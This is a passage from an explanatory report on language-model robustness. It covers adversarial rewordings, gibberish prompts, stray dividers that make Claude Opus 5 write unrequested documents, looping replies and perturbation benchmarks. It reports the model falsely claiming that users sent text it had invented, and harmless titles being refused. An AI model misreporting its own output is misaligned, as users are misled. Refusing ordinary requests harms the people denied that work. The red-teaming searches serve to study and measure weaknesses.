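Some of the rewordings may also have changed the question. Two people who checked a sample agreed with only 77% and 68% of the checking model's decisions that two questions were equivalent. The reported rate of zero errors in meaning comes from that same model. On the other hand, *REALISTA*, a later method for finding such rewordings, notes that searches like SECA's try only a limited set of variations, so SECA may have missed worse wordings.

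The successful rewordings were usually longer than the originals and used more varied vocabulary. Liang and colleagues suggest that these changes hide the point of the question. But they didn't test length separately, and the search may have produced longer questions whether or not length caused the errors.

Newer models have the same weakness when they answer from documents. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) tested ten models with a fixed set of documents and changed only the user's question. Its searches made the models less faithful to the documents, by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini. Most of the searches reworded the question, but one left it intact and added up to three tokens at the end. Like the SECA results, these results describe the worst wording a search could find.

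Some evidence suggests that rewording affects models less as they improve. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that a model's performance explains 92.4% of the variation in how consistently it handles different formulations of a task. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because a model that is nearly always right must also be consistent. But higher accuracy doesn't guarantee stability against irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues found that conversational training raised the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4's accuracy on MMLU from 58.5% to 78.5%, but also increased its worst-tenth drop from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

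### Is gibberish or natural wording the greater risk?

For most users, natural wording is probably a greater risk than gibberish found through a search, mainly because they encounter natural wording all the time. Liang gives the example of a student who restates a mathematics question to make it clearer. The gibberish only appears if someone creates it and gets it into the input.

Software can also detect gibberish more easily than rewordings. Liang and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how unpredictable each prompt was, with an allowance for the irregularities of normal writing. On Llama-3-3B, the gibberish prompts exceeded the allowance by 1,255 on average, compared with 0.60 for the SECA rewordings and 1.08 for the original questions. A filter that blocked unpredictable text would stop most of the gibberish but none of the typical rewordings.

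Untuned nonsense matters more for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and read files, program logs and web pages along the way. Much of this text is irrelevant to the next decision, and a wrong answer at one step can affect all the later ones. A gibberish filter would give limited protection, since ordinary web pages also changed GPT-5.4's answers.

We can't tell from the published figures how much the harm from nonsense text differs from the harm from rewording, because the pseudo-word study measured average effects while the rewording studies searched for the worst case. A fair comparison would ask the same models the same questions with randomly chosen rewordings and randomly chosen nonsense, and repeat each version often enough to separate the effect from chance.

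## Why can stray symbols make a model stop following instructions?

Stray symbols can make a chat model continue a message as if it were an unfinished document instead of replying to it. In July 2026, users found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered a bare row of dashes with an essay, a short story or an invented conversation. In a related failure, the model reaches the end of its own reply and keeps repeating the same words instead of stopping.

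### Continuing a text and answering a message

Developers first train a chat model only to continue text, as a base model does. If it receives a question at that stage, it may answer, but it may also write more questions, because lists of questions are common in text too.

In the second stage, post-training, the model learns to treat one block of text as a user's request and the next as its own reply. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026), an essay by a researcher trained in social psychology, describes this stage as narrowing the range of likely continuations. Post-training doesn't remove the model's ability to continue a document, which it still needs when a user asks for a story.

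A chat model has to infer from its input whether a message is complete. The hidden markers of the chat template show where the message ends, but the model can also use the form of the text as a clue. "What is the capital of France?" looks finished. Three dashes often appear at the top of a file or between two sections, so more text usually follows them. If a model gives the form too much weight relative to the marker, it continues the message instead of responding to it.

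### Claude Opus 5 and the row of dashes

On 27 July, three days after the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, users on X described odd replies from the model to messages that contained a divider made of dashes. Some replies began with a colon, as if completing someone else's sentence. One user suggested that the model had treated the user's turn as unfinished.

*I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), a post on the personal technology blog Austin's Nerdy Things, is the most detailed test of this behaviour. The blogger made 649 calls to the model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and 720 through Anthropic's own service. Claude Opus 5 itself ran the probes and drafted the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then reviewed the findings, recalculated the statistics and rejected two of the claims. No independent researchers reviewed the study before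 it appeared, but the blogger published the test programs and all the raw replies.

One experiment compared short messages in 72 calls, none of which included a system prompt (instructions that a developer can place before the user's message).

| Message | Mean reply length in tokens |
|---|---|
| `##` | 1,849 |
| Ten dashes | 1,399 |
| `---` | 1,326 |
| `___` | 666 |
| `===` | 464 |
| `***` | 254 |
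| `<hr>`, `...`, `1.`, `>` and similar | 84–223 |
| `--` | 96 |
| `-` | 91 |
| `hi` | 34 |

With two dashes, the model correctly replied that the message looked empty. With three, it often wrote a document.

The blogger thinks the triggers work because they are valid Markdown, a simple way of formatting plain text. In Markdown, `##` starts a heading and `---` draws a horizontal line. In HTML, the language of web pages, `<hr>` draws the same line, but it had no effect, so the idea of a dividing line can't be the trigger.

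This rule doesn't fit all the results. In standard Markdown, a single dash and `1.` each start a list, and `>` starts a quotation, yet none of them triggered documents. A row of equals signs with no text above it has no special meaning in Markdown, but it had some effect. Most of the triggers usually appear above or between longer pieces of text, which may matter more than whether they are valid Markdown.

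The averages are also imprecise. The blogger lists 15 messages, so each average comes from only about five replies. Ten identical calls with `---` produced replies of 17 to 4,867 tokens. If four replies had 90 tokens each and a fifth had 4,867, the mean would be 1,045, even though the model handled the message well four times out of five. The large gap between `--` and `---` is probably real, because later experiments often produced documents from `---`, but the order of the triggers could easily change if the test were repeated.

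The wide range of lengths may come from the first few tokens of the reply. Suppose a model is almost evenly split between "Your", which would begin a note that the message is empty, and "The", which would begin a story. Chance decides which token it writes, and each later token has to fit the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce a 20-token note in one call and a 4,000-token story in the next.

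A message of three dashes contains no task, so a model that replies with a story has invented a request rather than disobeyed one, and the test doesn't strictly measure durability. A better test would put a stray divider at the end of a real request. The first reports on X seem closer to that situation, but the blogger didn't measure how often a stray divider causes trouble.

### A half-finished word as evidence

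Some of the replies started in the middle of a word or clause. The blogger considered whether this happened because text from the service's own template was leaking into the reply or because the model was continuing the user's text.

To tell them apart, the blogger sent the first lines of a settings block, which many website programs expect at the top of a page:

- `---`
- `layout: post`

Several replies began with `_id:`, `_title:` or `_categories:`. Joined to the user's last word, these make `post_id:`, `post_title:` and `post_categories:`, which are plausible setting names. A fixed piece of leaked text would not fit that word so neatly. The blogger concluded that the model was continuing the message rather than leaking a template.

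The experiment doesn't rule out every fault in the template. The model would also have continued the user's last word if the service had left out the marker that closes the user's turn. But when the message was "The quick brown fo", which breaks off mid-word, the model replied in all 12 calls that the message seemed cut off. A missing marker is therefore unlikely, since without it the model would probably have continued this message too. When the broken word was in a settings block, as in `title: The Carto`, the model continued the block.

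So the model could recognize an incomplete message, but its response depended on the kind of text. It treated broken prose as the sender's mistake and a broken settings block as a file to complete. It probably received the closing marker in both cases but gave it less weight when the text looked like a document.

### Invented users

The model also confused the two speakers inside its own replies. In one case, it wrote a user's message about learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother that broke off at "Am I". It then produced a marker that opens its private reasoning, noted that the user's message was incomplete, and gave advice on the dough, as if a user had sent the message. The blogger found stray markers of this kind in about 1% of the replies.

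Other users found a trigger made of ordinary words. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the message "see the below" followed by a long dash, with no text after it. Opus 5 sometimes wrote the missing text itself, and users could choose the kind of text by asking it to see the "story" or the "math proof" below. When asked why it had written the text, the model consistently replied that the user had sent it.

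That claim is a hallucination. Nicholls got the same response to follow-up questions and found false claims in the documents. One document was a journal's rejection letter for a study Nicholls never carried out. The model had access to saved notes about Nicholls from earlier conversations, and its replies mixed accurate details from them with invented ones. The accurate details make the invented ones more believable, so the replies are more misleading than a story about a stranger.

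Some users suspected that the invented messages were private messages from other people. Nicholls thinks this is very unlikely. The messages contained expressions typical of Claude's own style, and many included details from Nicholls's life that couldn't have come from a stranger's conversation. The model could also produce such messages without a leak, because post-training includes many examples of what users write, and the model can imitate them like any other text. However, only Anthropic could check whether any of the text matches a real conversation.

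Tang and colleagues cite this LessWrong post as a sign of glitch tokens in Claude Opus 5, but the evidence points to a different cause. The model seems to read the text correctly but misjudge whose turn it is. It can also reply correctly to the same message on another try. On Nicholls's first attempt with "see the below", the model sensibly answered that nothing had arrived. On the second, it wrote a short biography of Nicholls's late father.

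### A system prompt that describes a conversation

The blogger then looked for a way to stop the model from inventing documents. The following results come from Anthropic's own service, with `---` as the user's message. "Reasoning" means the model could work through the problem before it replied.

| System prompt | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|
| None | 7–10 of 12 |
| None, with reasoning | 10 of 12 |
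| "You are a helpful assistant." | 9 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant.", with reasoning | 1 of 12 |
| One line describing a chat with a user | 0 of 24 |

The line that worked told the model that it was Claude and was chatting with a user through a messaging interface. With that line, the model asked for clarification every time. "You are a helpful assistant" gives the model a role but doesn't mention a conversation, which may be why it didn't help by itself.

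Reasoning helped only when combined with a system prompt. Without a system prompt, the model still wrote documents in 10 of 12 calls with reasoning on. The blogger suggests that the model needs some sign of a conversation before it can consider that the message might be empty. The larger test on Anthropic's service didn't confirm an earlier test on Bedrock, which had suggested that reasoning fixed the problem. Replies in the Bedrock test averaged 209 tokens at the highest reasoning setting and 2,794 with reasoning off, but that test used only four calls for each setting.

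All these groups are small. If the true failure rate with the successful line were 12%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 24 calls. Likewise, 9 in 12 is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 91%. The data show that the successful line makes a large difference, but not that it eliminates failures.

Reports from Claude's website cast doubt on the conclusion in Austin's Nerdy Things that ordinary chatbots are safe from the problem because nearly all of them have a system prompt. Nicholls got several hundred strange replies there, even though the site had added saved notes about Nicholls to the input, which gave the model plenty of evidence that it was talking to a person. However, Nicholls used "see the below", while the blogger tested the remedy, a line about a messaging interface, on `---`. That line might work less well against a message that explicitly promises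 more text.

Other users had mixed results. In the discussion under *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one person reproduced the behaviour about 70% of the time. Another failed in more than 30 attempts on the website but succeeded through Anthropic's service for developers, with both Opus 5 and another Claude model, Fable. A third compared several accounts and concluded that some couldn't produce the behaviour, perhaps because the website handles messages from those accounts differently. The post also reports that the trigger worked on Opus 4.8, the previous version.

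Anthropic may have changed something soon afterwards. From 2 August, Nicholls could no longer reliably trigger the behaviour in Opus 5, although Opus 4.8 still responded to it. A LessWrong user also thought the company had fixed the website. Anthropic had not commented publicly when Nicholls wrote the essay, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had retrained the model, changed the hidden instructions or filtered certain messages. The reports cover only models available that summer, so they don't show whether later models have the same weakness.

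### Harmless titles that stopped the reply

The blogger found another failure while testing unfinished titles. Anthropic's service ended all 12 replies to `# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of` as refusals, with no visible answer. Small changes to the title had large effects.

| Message | Refusals |
|---|---|
| `# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of` | 12 of 12 |
| `# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of Roads` | 7 of 12 |
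| `# Maintenance Log 447:` | 4 of 12 |
| `# Survey Log 447: The Cartographer of` | 1 of 12 |
| `# Maintenance Log: The Cartographer of` | 0 of 12 |
| `# Maintenance Log 447: The Blacksmith of` | 0 of 12 |

The refusals depended on a combination of parts of the title. Removing the number stopped them, and so did replacing the cartographer with a blacksmith. All the words are common, and a person would see nothing dangerous in putting them together.

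The title may have caused the refusals only indirectly. In some refused calls, the service counted 45–70 tokens of output but showed almost none of them. This suggests that the model had started to write and a safety filter then withheld the text, possibly because of something in that text rather than the title. Refusals ended 10.7% of the 720 calls on Anthropic's service, and nearly all of these refusals occurred in tests with unfinished documents, so such messages failed this way fairly often.

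### Why some replies don't stop

A model ends its reply by generating a special end token. If it keeps generating other tokens, the reply continues until it reaches a limit set by the service or the developer.

In one of the blogger's tests, Claude Opus 5 received an empty message, and its private reasoning appeared in the visible reply. Within about 1,500 characters it had drafted a good two-sentence answer, but it didn't produce the end marker. Instead, it wrote "Done." 27 times, "Final." 23 times and "Answer." 22 times, along with many similar lines. After 5,333 characters, it wrote that it was stuck in a loop and gave the answer it had drafted earlier.

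Repetition can sustain itself because a model predicts the next token partly from what it has just written. After "Done. Done. Done.", another "Done." is a likely continuation. In *Non-Halting Queries*, Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2025) worked out when such a loop becomes permanent. They first saw endless replies while sending random nonsense questions to a system that adds retrieved documents to the prompt.

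Their proof applies at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most probable token. It uses three numbers:

- w, the size of the context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can use at once
- b, the number of tokens in the reply before the loop starts
- c, the number of tokens in one round of the loop

The reply never ends if it is still following the loop after b + c + w tokens. The model's next token depends only on the tokens in its window, and the same window always gives the same next token. Once the window contains only the loop, its contents eventually repeat, so the model continues the loop indefinitely.

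For example, if the window holds only four tokens and the reply is "Well A B A B A B", then w = 4, b = 1 and c = 2, so the loop should become permanent after seven tokens.

| Tokens written | Tokens in the window | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A B A B | A |
| 6 | B A B A | B |
| 7 | A B A B | A |

After seven tokens, the window is the same as it was after five, so the next token must again be A. After eight, the window is the same as it was after six, so the next token must be B, and the model repeats A and B forever. The end marker isn't part of this loop, so the model never outputs it.

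The loop can end while the user's message or the word "Well" is still in the context window. Each repetition moves these older tokens further back or pushes them out, so the model receives a slightly different input and may choose a different token. A reply can therefore repeat itself many times and still recover, as Claude Opus 5's did.

In practice, few loops run long enough to meet the condition. With a window of 128,000 tokens, a model would have to repeat itself for more than 128,000 tokens, and most services would cut off the reply long before that. The proof also assumes that the service drops the oldest text when the window fills. If the service stops the reply instead, the loop ends. Even at temperature 0, small rounding errors can occasionally change the chosen token.

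At higher temperatures, the model can leave a loop through random sampling. If it had a 1% chance of leaving in each round, it would have about a 63% chance of leaving within 100 rounds. But the chance per round may shrink as the repetition continues, so a long loop can still last until the service cuts it off.

Hammouri and colleagues also searched for short prompts that cause endless loops in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model. They chose 10,000 random pairs of tokens and, for each pair, used a gradient-based search to look for a three-token prompt that would make the model keep repeating it. The search found such prompts, made of unusual token combinations, for 1,512 pairs (15%).

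Hammouri and colleagues describe earlier work by Ivgi and colleagues, which found that models' typical failures change as they grow and train on more text. Weaker models tend to repeat themselves, while stronger ones tend to produce garbled text and then hallucinations. Repetition is easy to notice, but if this pattern holds, less repetition won't necessarily mean more true answers.

### Loops after ordinary questions

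A model can get stuck repeating itself even when the prompt contains no odd symbols. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports asking Gemini 3.1 Pro a routine question in Portuguese about running two programs. The model displayed its private reasoning and then repeated "Done" for hundreds of lines. The resemblance to the Claude case suggests that models from different companies can fail to move from reasoning to a finished reply.

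A model can also write a complete reply and then start again. In *Regression*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user tested 30 short opening turns with GPT-5.5. The model wrote its whole reply twice in 20 of them and repeated part of it in another six. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in none of the 30. The billed token count showed that GPT-5.5 had generated the second copy, so this wasn't just a display fault.

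Strict output formats are another possible cause. Developers often require a reply in JSON, a format that programs can read, and the service then blocks any token that would break the format. JSON permits unlimited blank space between its parts, so the model can still add blank lines. In *Structured output with responses API returns tons of \n\n\n\n*, a 2025 thread, a reply written on OpenAI's behalf acknowledges that GPT-4.1 could add a long run of blank lines after correct JSON. The reply suggests turning off streaming (piece-by-piece delivery), but another user objects that the problem occurred without it.

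A user in *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3* reports that Gemini 3 Flash wrote "end." repeatedly until it ran out of tokens. The user blames the required output format, saying the model couldn't find a token that both suited its answer and obeyed the format. Moving the formatting instructions into the prompt solved the problem for that user, which supports the explanation, though it is only one person's experience.

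These cases suggest other possible causes for the GPT-6 loop that Tang and colleagues cite from a single user report, such as a required format or a failure to produce the end marker. To identify a faulty token as the cause, someone would need to send the model the same text split into different tokens and see whether the loop disappeared.

A developer can make loops less likely with a frequency penalty, which lowers a token's score each time the token appears in the reply. If the repeated token leads the next best one by 5 points and the penalty is 0.1 points per appearance, the lead disappears after 50 repetitions. The penalty can also break a loop that would otherwise be permanent, provided it keeps counting tokens that have left the window. The next token then depends on the count as well as the window, so the proof no longer applies. However, a strong penalty can introduce errors into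 tables, program code and lists, which need to repeat some tokens.

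## How is durability tested, and how do current models score?

Researchers test durability by asking a model the same questions with and without a harmless change and comparing the answers. In a 2026 test on office tasks, small edits such as spelling mistakes, odd spacing and rewording lowered the scores of 11 models by 3 to 17 points. Models are less durable when following exact instructions. In another test, rewording a request for a fixed number of words cut the average success rate from 49% to 19%.

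### The steps of a sound test

1. Change the question in a way that keeps the correct answer, and have people check the result.
2. Ask the unchanged question several times to learn how often the answer varies by chance.
3. Ask the changed versions with the same settings and the same number of repeats.
4. Score every answer by the same rule.
5. Report the average change, the worst-case score, and how many answers got better or worse.

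People need to check questions that a language model has rewritten, because the rewriting can damage them. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a model replace words with synonyms and told it to keep technical terms. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the model still changed the answer option naming his best-known theory, the hierarchy of needs, to "Ladder of necessities". Someone who knew the theory might not recognize it under this name, so a wrong answer would be weak evidence of poor durability.

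*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) took more care with its changed texts. In the classification tasks, four people checked each one, and 70–90% passed for most kinds of edit. People then chose the correct answer without knowing the original one, and the researchers discarded any text whose answer had become unclear.

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) measured chance variation by giving each model the same prompt twice and scoring how well the replies agreed. The average score was 94.3 out of 100, so if a model scores 90 after an edit to the prompt, the edit accounts for only about 4 of the 10 lost points.

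To check whether a drop in accuracy could be chance, Kostić and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose result changed. In its common form, it is:

(losses − gains)² ÷ (losses + gains)

If losses and gains were equally likely, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The invented model in the first section lost 30 correct answers and gained 28, which gives 4 ÷ 58 = 0.07. With 44 losses and 14 gains, the result would be 900 ÷ 58 = 15.5, which chance would be unlikely to explain. A low value doesn't rule out an effect, since losses and gains can cancel out.

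### How scoring can distort the result

A short program can count words or check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but it can't easily determine whether two summaries mean the same thing. Researchers often use another language model, called a judge, for that.

Bogavelli and colleagues used GPT-4.1. It compared the replies to the original and changed prompts and decided whether their content differed. If it did, the judge rated both replies for qualities such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. The researchers then calculated:

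score = 1 − C × Q

C is the share of pairs whose content differs, and Q is the share of those pairs whose quality also differs. If 50 of 100 pairs differ in content, and 15 of those 50 also differ in quality, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, or 85 out of 100.

Any change in quality lowers this score, even an improvement. A model that wrote the same poor summary every time would get full marks. The judge's ratings can also vary, which may account for some of the 5.7 points that models lost on identical prompts. GPT-4.1 was the judge, generated the test data, and was one of the 11 models tested. It came second, and its role as judge might have favoured it.

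A strict scoring program can also distort the result. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) used a test that required the label "not_entailment", which Llama's tokenizer splits into five tokens. Llama models captured the intended meaning but didn't produce the exact label. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from Hua and colleagues that scoring can exaggerate a model's sensitivity by rejecting valid answers.

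### Small edits in office tasks

Bogavelli and colleagues built their test from 420 invented computer problems like those a company's support desk handles. The models summarized support cases and chats, answered questions from documents, and filled in form fields. The table shows scores averaged over five runs. Each loss is the unrounded score for the same prompt minus the unrounded score for small edits.

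| Model | Same prompt | Small text edits | Loss | Reordered prompt | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 2.6 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3 | 90.1 | 5.2 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 98.3 | 92.5 | 5.8 | 78.9 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 93.9 | 88.0 | 5.9 | 87.9 | 89.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5 | 88.2 | 5.3 | 73.0 | 88.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 93.0 | 85.3 | 7.6 | 83.0 | 85.0 |
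| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 96.6 | 84.5 | 12.1 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.1 | 83.3 | 8.8 | 66.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.3 | 82.9 | 12.4 | 68.5 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.5 | 79.2 | 14.3 | 66.3 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8 | 76.2 | 16.7 | 63.3 | 53.4 |

The small text edits are the closest to a test of durability. They include changes to spacing, spelling, punctuation and capital letters, but also to wording and tone, so the figures don't isolate the effect of stray symbols. These edits lowered scores by an average of 8.8 points. Reordering the parts of a prompt lowered them by 18.0 points, and translating the whole task lowered them by 15.1.

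Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop in score, from 92.8 to 53.4, when it had to read material in one language and reply in another. Some of that drop may be due to bad translations, because language models translated the material and no person checked it.

Requests for a particular output format lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, but a few combinations of model and format failed badly. For example, Gemma 3 12B never produced valid XML, a format for structured data. These requests also change what counts as a correct reply, so they test a model's skill with formats as well as its durability.

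### The small model that came third

Ministral 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, came third overall with 89.4, behind GPT-5.2 (91.0) and GPT-4.1 (90.2). It beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, by 2.1 points. Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size, came last with 69.5. Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that a model's training and design can matter more than its size.

The gap of almost 20 points between the two small models supports this conclusion well. Ministral's lead over gpt-oss-120b is less certain, because the larger model's overall score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the five runs.

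Ministral also started from a higher baseline because it gave nearly the same reply whenever it received the same prompt. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could, but OpenAI's reasoning models don't have that setting and may vary more for this reason. Small text edits lowered Ministral's score by 5.8 points from its own baseline, and GPT-5.2's by only 2.6.

The score measures consistency, so the result doesn't mean that Ministral wrote better summaries than the larger models. Ministral was also less consistent in some tests, losing 19 points when the prompt's parts changed order and scoring only 58.0 when it had to write in YAML, another structured format.

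### Which edits do the most damage?

Otmakhova and colleagues compared 17 kinds of edit on six tasks. They report flip rates for five of the tasks. For the sixth, finding names in a text, they report the average change in a graded score. The table shows their results for school mathematics problems and for instructions whose completion a program can check. The averages cover GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.

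| Edit | Mathematics, average | Mathematics, GPT-5 | Instructions, average | Instructions, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| Punctuation | 1.4% | 1.0% | 8.7% | 8.1% |
| Capital letters | 2.2% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Active to passive | 2.6% | 1.0% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Casual style | 4.0% | 4.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Singaporean English | 3.0% | 1.0% | 12.8% | 11.0% |
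| Negation | 12.8% | 7.0% | 23.2% | 23.0% |

The researchers conclude that natural, fluent edits generally do more damage than corrupted text, such as random punctuation or swapped letters. The difference is greatest in a task that asks which person a pronoun refers to. Changing a verb from active to passive altered 26.2% of results on that task, compared with 2.5% for random punctuation. These averages also include three small, older models. The passive reverses the order of the two names, so a model that relies partly on word order could easily pick the wrong person.

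Adding "not" often changes the correct answer, so the researchers updated the answer key and counted a model as stable if its answer changed to match. Negation therefore tests whether a model responds correctly to a new task, rather than whether its answer stays the same after a harmless change. Even excluding negation, changes to style and dialect hurt performance more on average than changes to spelling or punctuation.

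Corrupted text did comparatively more harm in instructions, an exception to the general pattern. Models often failed to distinguish the capital letters in a request from what the request said about capital letters. For example, a stray capitalized word could interfere with an instruction to write in lower case.

Each figure comes from about 100 examples. With 9 changes in 100, the true rate could be from about 4% to 16%, so small differences in the table mean little. The flip rates also include changes due to chance.

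### Why the benchmarks disagree

Romanou and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in *Brittlebench*. Typing errors and changes in spacing lowered even the largest models' accuracy by several points, while paraphrases did little harm and sometimes helped open-weight models.

*Brittlebench* reports the drop in accuracy, while *FLUKE* reports the flip rate. If a paraphrase makes as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, the flip rate shows the changes but accuracy stays the same.

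The paraphrases also differ in style. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may make a question easier by rewriting it in standard language or in the style that models prefer. The casual and Singaporean versions in *FLUKE* move the text away from standard written English, which would make it harder.

The amount of damage to the words matters too. When Otmakhova and colleagues made the smallest edits they could, misspellings changed only 1% of GPT-4o's mathematics results. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), swapping letters lowered the same model's accuracy on similar problems from 90% to 70%, even though it reasoned step by step. This second test had 100 problems and probably used more typing errors per question than the first.

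Kostić and colleagues compared the effects of synonyms and changes in sentence structure on 23 models, using three tests. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by 7.7 points on average and new sentence structures by only 1.6. The gap was much smaller when models had to find an answer in a passage, where synonyms lowered scores by 3.4 points and new structures by 2.7. The researchers had left the answer unchanged in these passages, which may be one reason synonyms did less harm than on MMLU.

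The researchers believe that models rely more on familiar words than on grammar. The example of Maslow's theory suggests another explanation, that some of the synonyms made questions unanswerable. Every model has to guess at such questions, however durable it is.

None of these benchmarks specifically targets glitch tokens or improbable bigrams, so a good score is weak evidence about rare faulty tokens.

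### Instructions with exact requirements

IFEval++, the instruction test that Dong and colleagues scored with reliable@k, includes both reworded instructions and instructions with changed requirements. The table shows GPT-5's results for each kind of change.

| Versions that GPT-5 had to pass | Share passed |
|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4% |
| Original and three with changed requirements or tasks | 88.7% |
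| Original and three with an extra instruction | 86.5% |
| All ten | 78.4% |

The rewordings, which come closest to testing durability, reduced the score by only 5.5 points. A strict score also falls as versions are added, because each one is another chance to fail. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all four 84.6% of the time (0.959⁴) and all ten 65.8% of the time. Its actual scores were higher, so its failures were concentrated in certain prompts.

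Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with different word limits and found that a change as small as replacing "at most 600" with "at most 610" could make many of its replies fail.

Zhan and colleagues changed only the wording of a requirement. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, 100 short tasks that each called for an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Each model answered every version three times. The table gives the average success rate for 11 of the models, as the researchers left out two Gemini models that scored near zero.

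| Wording (N is the number of words) | Success |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | 36.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N | 28.9% |
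| Use no word count except N | 18.7% |

Chance can't explain these gaps. When the researchers reran the plain wording, "Answer using exactly N words", the success rate was 49.2%, almost the same as before. Unclear language doesn't fully explain them either. All five human judges agreed that "no length other than N words" required exactly N words, yet models followed it much less often than the plain request.

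Zhan and colleagues conclude that length, word order and negation all contribute. The negative wording "Do not fail to" did no harm. In a separate comparison of nine models, a positive wording that put the number at the end of the sentence lowered success from 54.9% to 36.7%.

Models did fairly well on every published wording that contains the phrase "exactly N words" and worse on every wording without it. They may have learned this common phrase better than the idea behind it, but a test would have to vary the phrase separately to confirm this.

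The problem also appeared when six of the models had to use a given word exactly once. Their success rate fell from 77.4% with a positive instruction to 44.3% with one that used "avoid". In most of the extra failures, the models left the word out, so they may have taken the instruction to mean that they should avoid the word itself. In the word-count task, accepting any answer of 8 to 12 words narrowed the gap, with success rates of 89.4% for the positive wording and 80.6% for "avoid".

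The word "avoid" sometimes helps. In a test that required replies to contain only valid JSON, it raised the success rate from 13.1% to 20.6%. Nearly all the failures were replies that a program couldn't read as JSON.

Wording can change which model ranks first. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain request for a word count, but with "Use no word count except N" it ranked fifth and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first. Of the pairs of models with a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% switched places. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off, so these results may understate what it can do.

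### Does durability come with skill?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* argues that a model becomes consistent once a task is easy for it, and that durability will therefore improve without special effort as models improve.

The researchers tested nine open-weight models on 100 examples from each of six datasets. Each example had 24 versions, one for each combination of two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and three noise settings. The noise settings were no noise, spaces replaced with something else (such as tabs), and a random string of 70 characters added at the beginning and end. A model counted as consistent on an example only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions.

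The models labeled film reviews as positive or negative with 95–97% accuracy and 81–94% consistency. Both measures were much lower on graduate-level science questions. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

To see how much of this consistency follows from accuracy alone, the researchers compared their results with chance. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each version would get all 24 right only 48% of the time. The real models did much better, but this baseline is easy to beat because some reviews are harder than others. A model that always gets 97 of 100 reviews right and always fails on the other three would also beat it, whether or not it is durable on difficult questions.

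Models that are equally accurate can still differ in durability. In the study, two gpt-oss models had almost the same accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the 120-billion-parameter model was consistent on 78% of them and the 20-billion-parameter model on only 56%. The overall correlation between accuracy and durability mainly reflects the difference between easy and hard datasets.

The other benchmarks give the claim mixed support. In *FLUKE*, GPT-5's results changed least on school mathematics, which is easy for it. The average flip rate there was 1.6%. But GPT-5 also follows nearly all the original IFEval instructions, and edits to those instructions changed 8.8% of its results. Romanou and colleagues found that leading commercial models scored higher on average than open-weight models but lost about as many points. They often ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt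 its performance.

High accuracy on a task is therefore a good sign of durability, especially when the answer is a simple label, but it isn't enough for long or exact instructions. The study didn't include closed models or inputs designed to cause errors, so it can't support relying on accuracy alone in those cases.

### Does size help?

Larger models within the same family are usually more durable. Bogavelli and colleagues found this in the Gemma 3 and gpt-oss families. They also report that scores rise from GPT-5 nano (84.4) through GPT-5 mini (88.6) to GPT-5.2 (91.0), but GPT-5.2 is newer as well as larger.

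Beyond a certain size, a larger model may not be more durable. In *FLUKE*, edits to mathematics problems changed 10.8% of results in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 4.2% in the 70-billion version and 5.5% in the 405-billion version. Size helped most with surface changes, such as spelling, and much less with negation, which changed 22% of results in the smallest model and 18% in the largest.

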